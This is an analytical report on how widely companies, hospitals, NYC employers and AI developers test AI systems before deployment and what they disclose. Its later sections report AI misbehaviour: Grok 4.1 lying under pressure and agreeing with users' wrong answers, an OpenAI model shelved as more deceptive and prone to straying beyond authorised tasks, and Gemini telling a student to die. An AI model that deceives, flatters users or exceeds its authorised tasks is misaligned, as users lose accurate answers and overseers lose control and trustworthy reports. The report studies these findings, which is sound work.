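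McKinsey used the answers to place each organisation on a scale of "responsible AI maturity", meaning how far it has developed practices to keep its AI safe, fair and lawful. The scale has four levels:

1. The organisation has developed foundational practices.
2. It is integrating them into its work.
3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. It has a comprehensive and proactive programme in full operation.

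The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3. The Asia-Pacific region had the highest score, at 2.5, followed by Europe at 2.3 and North America and Latin America, both at 2.2. Latin America gained the most (0.4) and North America the least (0.1).

An average on this scale is a poor guide to how many companies run checks. If 70 per cent of organisations were at level 2 and 30 per cent at level 3, the average would be 2.3. It would also be 2.3 if 35 per cent were at level 1, 20 per cent at level 2, 25 per cent at level 3 and 20 per cent at level 4, but then 45 per cent of organisations would have all the necessary practices, rather than 30 per cent. The scale also has no level for an organisation that has done nothing.

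McKinsey found that only about 30 per cent of organisations reached level 3 or higher in strategy, in governance, or in their controls on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction). It added agentic AI to the scale in the latest round. If the low agentic AI scores count towards the overall average, which rose from 2.0 to 2.3, organisations improved slightly more than that on the older measures.

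The fall in the share of organisations without responsible-AI policies, from 24 to 11 per cent, comes from a McKinsey question about the effects of such policies, for example on customer trust or costs. One possible answer was that the organisation had not implemented any. The percentages exclude respondents who chose no answer. Someone whose company has no policies could easily skip a question about their effects, so the true share may be higher than 11 per cent. The fall is still large enough that it probably reflects a real change among companies of this kind.

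McKinsey also asked which risks respondents considered relevant and which ones their organisations were actively mitigating. Stanford HAI gives the figures for 15 risks, including these nine:

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Gap, in points | Actively mitigated a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 | 53% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 | 50% |
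| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 | 46% |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 11 | 38% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 | New in this round |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 | 26% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 | 29% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 | 9% |

The gap between the share of organisations that saw a risk and the share that acted on it was widest for systems that take actions nobody intended, where the second share was two thirds of the first. The gap was also wider for explainability (how well people can understand why a system gave a certain result) than for intellectual property and privacy, although McKinsey describes it as especially pronounced for those two. Companies are working on the risks they already know from ordinary software and office work, and are further behind on those that come with newer AI systems.

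The gap for physical safety is only two points, but this is not necessarily reassuring, because hardly any respondents thought the risk applied to them. That may be right for a bank or an advertising agency. The gap also doesn't measure the share of organisations that recognise a risk and ignore it, because respondents can report mitigating a risk they don't consider relevant. Some must have done so a year earlier, when 9 per cent were mitigating physical safety risks and only 6 per cent called them relevant.

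A company can mitigate a risk without checking for it before deployment. A law firm that has a partner read every AI-drafted document is mitigating inaccuracy, perhaps well, even if it has never measured how often the software invents a case. The 71 per cent figure for mitigating inaccuracy is therefore an upper limit on the share of these organisations that test for it, and the real share could be far lower.

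### Why the answers range from a third to two thirds

The largest source of confusion is treating a company's AI policy as evidence that it tests its systems. BCG found that 85 per cent of respondents were implementing responsible AI but only 25 per cent had a fully mature framework. It describes companies that begin with policies and basic training, while testing and evaluation are "often underdeveloped" or missing. Nearly a quarter of companies prioritised rolling out these basics quickly, while 30 per cent were building a deeper technical foundation even if that took longer.

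DSIT's random sample shows the same pattern in cyber security, an older field than AI governance. Among UK businesses, 36 per cent had a formal cyber security policy, 30 per cent had carried out a risk assessment in the past year, 18 per cent had audited their systems for vulnerabilities, and 13 per cent had done penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a company's systems with its permission. Penetration testing is the nearest equivalent to red-teaming an AI system. The share of these businesses reported as doing "checks" could therefore be 36 or 13 per cent, depending on whether the word means having a policy or doing penetration testing.

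Reported testing rates also vary widely by type of test. In Applause's survey, 33 per cent of respondents used red-teaming, while 61 per cent used people to grade a system's answers to prompts. Such grading can be a safety evaluation if the graders look for harmful answers and work to a fixed standard. Datacentre Solutions opened its article with the red-teaming figure, reporting it as evidence that only a third of organisations test rigorously. But the figure is a share of developers and testers, so a company with ten respondents would be counted ten times.

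A security review is also different from a safety evaluation. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. A security team would check where the recordings go, who can open them, and whether an outsider could steal them. The software could pass all these checks and still write down ten times the dose the doctor prescribed. Somebody would have to compare transcripts with recordings to find that error, but the hospital would count towards the World Economic Forum's 64 per cent even if nobody made the comparison.

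Large firms are more likely to run checks, and commercial surveys reach more of them. In the World Economic Forum's analysis, a "small" employer has up to 1,000 staff, while DSIT counts any business with 250 or more as large. In the UK, 72 per cent of large businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, against 30 per cent of all businesses, a gap about as big as the one between the two surveys' figures for AI. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 49 per cent of UK businesses with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 28 per cent of those with fewer than ten.

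Many respondents answer for programmes they run themselves. More than a third of the World Economic Forum's respondents were heads of information security, who would be admitting to a gap in their own work if they said their company had no process for assessing AI tools. It is hard to say how much this raises the figures, because nobody has compared the answers with the companies' records.

Honest respondents may also not know the answer. Ipsos asked to speak to the person with the most responsibility for cyber security at each business, yet 22 per cent of them didn't know whether the business had insurance against cyber attacks. It is much harder to know whether every department had its AI tools checked, especially in a company with 50,000 employees, but the World Economic Forum's published results contain only "yes" and "no", with no "don't know".

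A company that checks only some of its AI systems gives the same survey answer as one that checks all of them. A business that has written one impact assessment for one chatbot counts towards Gallagher's 44 per cent. The World Economic Forum separates organisations that review their AI tools periodically (40 per cent) from those that assess them only once (24 per cent), but these figures don't measure how many of their tools they cover. A single assessment can be out of date within months if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

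### The share of firms and the share of systems

The share of firms that run checks can be very different from the share of AI systems that are checked. Suppose ten large firms have 50 AI systems each and 90 small firms have two each, for a total of 680 systems. Eight of the large firms and 16 of the small ones have a process for checking AI before deployment, so 24 per cent of firms run checks. If those firms check all their systems, about 64 per cent of systems are checked.

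If those 24 firms check everything they deploy, the large ones check 400 systems and the small ones 32, so 432 of the 680 systems, or 64 per cent, are checked. A random survey of all 100 firms would correctly find that about a quarter run checks, and a survey of only the large firms would correctly find that 80 per cent do.

If each of the eight large firms checks only the five systems it considers riskiest, the number of checked systems falls to 72 (40 in the large firms and 32 in the small ones), or 11 per cent of the total. The survey results stay the same, because the same 24 firms still have a process.

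A figure of 11 per cent isn't necessarily worse than one of 64 per cent, because a company could prevent most of the harm with a few well-chosen checks. BCG recommends that companies let low-risk uses through quickly and concentrate on the systems that could do the most damage. The harm rate h depends on how much of the risky use goes through a good check. Counting the systems checked wouldn't show this, because a chatbot that talks to a million customers would count the same as a tool that sorts one manager's calendar, when it should count for more. No survey in the table measures either systems or use.

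A business that runs no checks of its own may still be using a well-tested AI system. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a well-known chatbot won't have red-teamed it, but the developer may have done so extensively. Many businesses rely on their suppliers in this way. When DSIT asked businesses about buying software, 38 per cent said cyber security was not a major concern because they buy from established companies. Only 15 per cent formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. However, a developer can't test for everything a business might do with its system.

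### What "few" can mean, and whether checks are spreading

It is fair to say that few businesses in general run formal safety checks, if "few" means a minority. In the best sample, about a quarter of businesses that use or are considering AI have security practices for it, as do no more than about 35 per cent of actual users. Some of those practices are only rules for staff, so the share that tests anything before deployment is probably lower. Even in samples that over-represent careful companies, only a minority run checks that take technical work, as Applause's figure for red-teaming shows.

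In surveys that lean towards large organisations, about half or more report some formal approach to AI risk. Gallagher found that 43 per cent of businesses had no formal framework for managing AI risk, so at most 57 per cent had one, which is close to PwC's figure of 51 per cent. These figures may be inflated, but only an enormous bias could turn a true share of 5 or 10 per cent into 50, so it is wrong to say that large companies mostly do nothing. Nobody has measured how many AI systems go through a check, so the surveys don't support the claim that few do.

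Checks before deployment do seem to be spreading, but the most striking evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares two different groups of people. In the World Economic Forum's surveys, the share of respondents reporting such checks rose from 37 to 64 per cent. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents, and the next edition had 804. The 27-point gap would be far too large to be chance in random samples of these sizes, where the margin of error would be about six points, but these samples weren't random, and the new respondents may have come from more careful organisations.

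A rough calculation suggests that a change in who was surveyed doesn't explain the whole rise. Suppose 321 of the 804 respondents came from organisations just like those in the earlier survey, and 37 per cent of these still had a process. For the overall figure to reach 64 per cent, 82 per cent of the other 483 would need one. That is possible if the World Economic Forum recruited very differently in the second year, but it's more likely that part of the rise is real.

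Other surveys show a similar pattern. In BCG's surveys, the share of respondents implementing responsible AI rose from 52 per cent in 2022 to 85 per cent in 2025, while the share with fully mature frameworks rose only from 16 to 25 per cent. In the AI Index–McKinsey survey, the share of organisations actively mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 percentage points in a year. Policies have spread much faster than the harder technical work. Progress has also been uneven, with the share of organisations mitigating risks to equity and fairness falling from 29 to 22 per cent and the share mitigating risks to physical safety falling from 9 to 5 per cent.

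Even if checks spread rapidly, many businesses may still use unchecked AI, because AI use is growing too. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI rose from 12.2 per cent in the spring of 2025 to 19.2 per cent a year later. If the World Economic Forum's figures had applied to these businesses, the share of all Canadian businesses using AI without a security check would have fallen only from 7.7 to 6.9 per cent. The share of AI-using businesses with a check would have had to rise from 37 to 60 per cent just to keep the number without one from growing. Among ordinary businesses, that share was probably lower in both years, and if it rose more slowly than this, the number using unchecked AI went up.

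No official survey can yet show a trend. DSIT asked about AI for the first time in its latest survey, and Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics on businesses' use of AI from 2027. Of the businesses DSIT asked, 24 per cent had security practices for AI and another 38 per cent planned to introduce them within 12 months. If they all did, the share with such practices would reach 62 per cent. DSIT's next survey should help show how many carried out their plans. Some may not, and even established practices can lapse. Among small UK businesses, the share that had carried out a cyber security risk assessment rose from 41 to 48 per cent in one year and fell back to 41 per cent in the next.

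## What outsiders can verify about company checks

Almost every figure from the business surveys depends on companies describing their own practices. Outsiders can check those practices only where a company has to publish something about them, or chooses to. New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare law that requires both a check on an AI system and public proof of it. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or decide promotions have had to get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the tool.

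### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

A bias audit compares how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a job that 100 men and 100 women apply for. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The required audit also leaves out age and disability, and doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees.

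In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for these documents in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) a notice to candidates. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

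The rate among employers in general may be even lower, because the researchers included employers whose audits they had already found in an earlier search. Most of the sample came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates and from leading internship providers.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. For example, an employer needs an audit if it gives the score from CV-scoring software half the weight in its decision and splits the rest between an interview and a writing test. Another employer using the same software doesn't need one if it weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers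 their use of a tool, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no documents and can't tell whether there should be any. They list seven possible reasons, which have different legal consequences:

| Why a search might find nothing | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated hiring tool | No |
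| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit done and keeps the results private | Yes |
| It has had an audit done and sends candidates the notice by email or post | Not as far as the notice is concerned |
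| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them and two supplied an audit. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It would count among the employers without an audit, even though the law had changed what it did.

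The posted audits also look suspiciously good. Of their 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. If these accounts are right, some audits remain unpublished, and their results are worse than those the public can see.

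A longer search found more audits but broadly similar results. Gerchick and colleagues looked for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public register. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

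Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also advances 10 of the 50 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 50 are women, the tool advances 52 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.69. This is the extreme case, but an auditor who excludes these applicants can't rule it out.

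### How New York enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints. According to DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, people can report an employer that used a tool without an audit, a posted summary or the required notices. But an applicant who never got a notice is unlikely to learn that software scored her application.

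The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that offers help with bias audits, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

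The Comptroller's staff also repeated one of the department's own reviews. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has tested these potential violations in court. Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so the review couldn't find employers that should have posted one and hadn't.

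The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the methods it had used were unlikely to find any. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that did not depend on complaints.

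The department may since have become stricter. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner and more money and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The counts of posted audits all predate these changes.

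### Hospitals that test their models

US hospitals report far more testing than businesses in general. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey by the American Hospital Association. It covers predictive AI, such as a model that estimates which patients are likely to return soon after discharge. In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used such models within their electronic health records, up from 66 per cent in 2023. The hospitals that used them gave these answers about testing:

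| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |

Unlike the general business surveys, this one gives some idea of how many of its systems an organisation checks. The share of hospitals that did any testing for bias rose by only one point, but those that tested were covering more of their models. A yes-or-no question about bias testing would not have captured this improvement.

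The distinction also explains why the share of hospitals that tested for bias in 2023 can be reported as either fewer than half or nearly three quarters. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported on a *Health Affairs* study that found 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Those shares are close to the 63 and 44 per cent that evaluated all or most of their models, so the study probably did not count hospitals that had tested only a few.

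These figures are self-reports, and nobody inspected the tests. They are better than most self-reports because the association invited every US hospital, and 51 per cent of the general hospitals outside the federal government responded in 2024. The researchers also weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't. The person answering, typically the chief information officer, could say that they didn't know whether the models had been tested. In 2024, 15 per cent gave this answer about accuracy and 21 per cent about bias, while only about 3 and 5 per cent reported no testing at all.

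Hospitals are a poor guide to other businesses. A wrong prediction can injure a patient, medicine has used predictive models for decades, and two thirds of the surveyed hospitals had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI. Testing is also easier for hospitals than for many companies. A hospital that predicts which patients will return within 30 days can later count how many did, but a firm whose chatbot writes sales emails has no comparable set of correct answers to check against. The survey doesn't show how thoroughly the same hospitals test chatbots or transcription software.

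In 2024, 86 per cent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 per cent of independent hospitals. Hospitals in larger systems were also more likely to test their models locally. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions about AI in its latest questionnaire, so later results should show whether smaller hospitals are catching up.

### Published policies and certificates

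Most industries have neither a law like New York's nor a national survey like the hospitals', so outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. The AI Company Data Initiative, a project of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, has collected data on 1,000 companies in 13 sectors. Fowler (2026), who works for the foundation, reports in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that 48 per cent of them disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines.

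Among the companies with a strategy, 71 per cent included principles such as ethical or trustworthy AI, and 76 per cent reported that management oversees it. Only 41 per cent made their AI policies accessible to employees or required employees to acknowledge them. Staff who have never seen a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot can't be expected to follow it. Fowler also reports that 68 per cent of the companies with a strategy did not adequately assess the wider effects of their AI on society.

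That last figure is the closest the data come to a count of impact assessments, but it isn't one. A company might assess how a credit model treats applicants without considering society at large. It might also keep its assessment private, for the same legal reasons that discourage New York employers from posting bad audits. As with the missing audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped the assessment or did one and didn't publish it.

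A company that wants outside confirmation can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, and an independent certification body checks whether it does. This is better evidence than a survey answer because an outsider has seen the procedures and some of the records. But the certificate applies to how the company manages AI, within a stated scope that may cover only part of the business, and doesn't certify that any particular model is safe. The certifier checks that the company has a testing procedure and follows it, but doesn't repeat the tests, so a certified software company could still sell a transcription tool that gets drug doses wrong.

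### Incidents and the risks companies had disclosed

Companies have less freedom over what they tell investors. Those registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures in *Whose Risks Count?* to check whether companies had publicly recognised a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred.

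The researchers gathered entries from three public archives and merged the duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. Two language models then sorted the incidents, and the AI risks named in 18,229 company filings, into the same 24 types of risk. For the 1,901 incidents where it was possible, the researchers compared the incident's type with the risks in the company's last annual filing before the incident and any quarterly filings since, and then with those in its first filing after the incident.

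Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrates each main result. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings had already warned of this type of risk, so the incident counts as disclosed. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. No Alphabet filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

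Companies had disclosed the type of risk before the incident in 44.8 per cent of the 1,901 cases, only afterwards in 5.2 per cent, and not at all in 50 per cent. They reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

Company filings made before or after an incident covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58 per cent of cases where they supplied the AI system and in 24 per cent where they only used it. This fits the survey evidence that deployers do less than developers, though a deployer may cover AI under a general warning about faulty products.

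The 44.8 per cent figure doesn't measure the share of harmful systems that companies had checked. A carmaker can warn that its driver-assistance software might cause accidents without having tested it well, and a company can test for a risk but not disclose it because its lawyers consider it too small to mention. Almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

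The overall figure is weak evidence that companies foresaw their incidents. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the share disclosed beforehand was still 45 per cent. A company that lists many risks will match many incidents, whichever ones occur. The difference between types of harm holds up better under this test. With shuffled risk types, 29 per cent of harms to society would have counted as disclosed beforehand, but only 1 per cent actually did.

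In 2022, 68 per cent of incidents involved a type of risk that companies never disclosed. By the first half of 2026, the share had fallen to 26 per cent. Companies may have begun to examine their AI more carefully, or their lawyers may have added more warnings. The second explanation has a precedent in cyber security. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the warnings became less useful for predicting later breaches.

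The sample is also weak evidence about ordinary businesses, because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 per cent of the matched incidents. OpenAI is missing from the sample because it wasn't an SEC registrant, but it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud, makes up 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents but only 8 per cent of the matched ones, because the archives often list no company behind it.

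### Published evidence beside survey answers

Counting public documents gives a minimum for how many companies run checks, because an employer that posts a bias audit has almost certainly had one done, while others may have kept their checks private. Surveys give something closer to a maximum, because careful companies are more likely to take part and a company can often answer "yes" after checking only one system.

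For impact assessments, there is a large gap between what companies say they do and what they publish. In Gallagher's survey, 44 per cent of businesses said they had conducted them. In the AI Company Data Initiative's figures, 48 per cent of 1,000 companies had a strategy, and 32 per cent of those had adequately assessed the effects on society, or about 15 per cent of the total. The questions and samples differ too much for the gap to show how much companies exaggerate, and some of it must come from work that companies did but never published.

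## What AI developers test and what they publish

The companies that build AI models publish more about their tests than most businesses that use AI do. They usually publish the results in a model card or system card, a document that describes a new model. To see how far these results can be compared, Stanford HAI looked for seven leading models' scores on 18 public benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks measure general ability, and the other nine cover responsible AI. The responsible-AI benchmarks include BBQ (social bias), SimpleQA (factual accuracy) and StrongREJECT (resistance to jailbreaks). Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

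| Model | Developer | Ability scores found, of nine | Responsible-AI scores found, of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Stanford HAI found published results for 36 of 63 possible ability scores (57 per cent) and five of 63 possible responsible-AI scores (8 per cent). Almost every developer published some ability scores, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google came close to a full set. Stanford HAI found more than two responsible-AI scores for only one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

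The row for Grok 4.1 is wrong. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains scores on three of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks: WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons; Cybench, a set of hacking challenges; and MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to manipulate another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.1 therefore ties with Claude Opus 4.5, and the total rises to eight of 63, or 13 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of score is still wide, but other blanks in the table may also be wrong.

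The choice of benchmarks matters too. xAI also published Grok 4.1's scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, and on MASK, which tests whether it lies under pressure. Stanford HAI's nine benchmarks include neither of these public safety tests.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the gap exists because high ability scores help a company sell its model, while published risks could help someone sue the company. These developers also test their models internally, so they may have run a test even where a cell is empty.

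### From running a test to acting on it

A developer can keep a test result private, publish a result that can't be compared with another company's, or publish a comparable result and release the model regardless of the result. There are examples of all three among xAI's models.

In July 2025, xAI faced criticism for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results. By 20 August, the company had published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

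Nobody outside xAI can compare the results of its test for how often a model refuses harmful requests, because the company keeps the test's several thousand prompts, written in six languages, private. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier cards had mistakenly used only the English prompts, so the new results aren't comparable even with its own previous ones. Outsiders could hardly have caught the error without the prompts. xAI later dated its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) 12 August and corrected the results of four tests five days after that, including MASK and a test on self-harm.

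On MASK, a test that other companies can also run, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering lied in 49 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent for Grok 4. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's wrong answer, rose from 7 to 19 per cent. xAI published these figures and released the model anyway.

OpenAI's tests affected two releases in 2026. In August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after concluding that it did reach the critical level and strengthening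 its protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). A limited set of organisations got access first.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

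This is strong evidence that a developer's test can stop a release, but OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is an assessment of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its reviewers criticised OpenAI for allowing its leadership to overrule its safety advisory group, and found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

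### Why the transparency scores fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their models and business practices. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what happens afterwards. Two researchers score each indicator separately and settle any disagreements, and the company can then respond. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

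Much of the fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Nine of the 13 were also in the 2024 edition, and they averaged 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged between 21 and 22. Excluding AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, the returning companies' average fell from 53 to 47. That drop of about six points is roughly a third of the headline fall of 17.

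Even those six points reflect changes in the questions as well as in behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model to have.

The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024, all 14 companies prepared their own reports. In 2025, only seven did, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six from public sources. Those six scored about half as high on average as the reports companies prepared themselves, partly because a company can disclose facts that outsiders could not have found. Mistral, whose score fell the most (37 points), had stopped preparing its own report. Among companies that prepared their own reports in both years, again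 excluding AI21 Labs, the average score fell by less than one point.

That small average change combines large gains and large losses. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Several important developers clearly became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it did not. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Even so, the fall from 58 to 40.69 greatly exaggerates the change at a typical company.

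Fewer than half of the 100 points concern safety tests. On those indicators, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk evaluation. These figures support Stanford HAI's finding and do not depend on its choice of nine benchmarks.

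### Who discloses safety evaluations

The AI Safety Index covers more than publication. Seven outside experts graded the nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers. The overall grades partly reflect policy positions, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The risk assessment grades are more useful here because they concern the tests that companies carry out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

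A failing grade can mean that a company ran few tests or that it published little about them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, and three of the four companies with failing grades didn't answer its survey.

The leading developers had gaps too. None had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial might give two groups of volunteers the same task related to making a weapon, let only one group use the model, and compare how far each group gets. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI also said that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use, so whether the tests came "before deployment" depends on whether use by the company's own staff counts as deployment.

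Developers disclose less about AI agents, such as products that book trips or update customer records. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025. They found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

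These figures also cover only what developers published, since the researchers didn't test the agents or inspect any company's records. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Developers of agents for businesses disclosed the least, with 66 per cent of the safety information left blank, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. They tended to cite security certificates and legal compliance as evidence of safety, rather than citing tests of how the agent behaves.

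### Outside assessors and what they can publish

Two developers have since given outsiders closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

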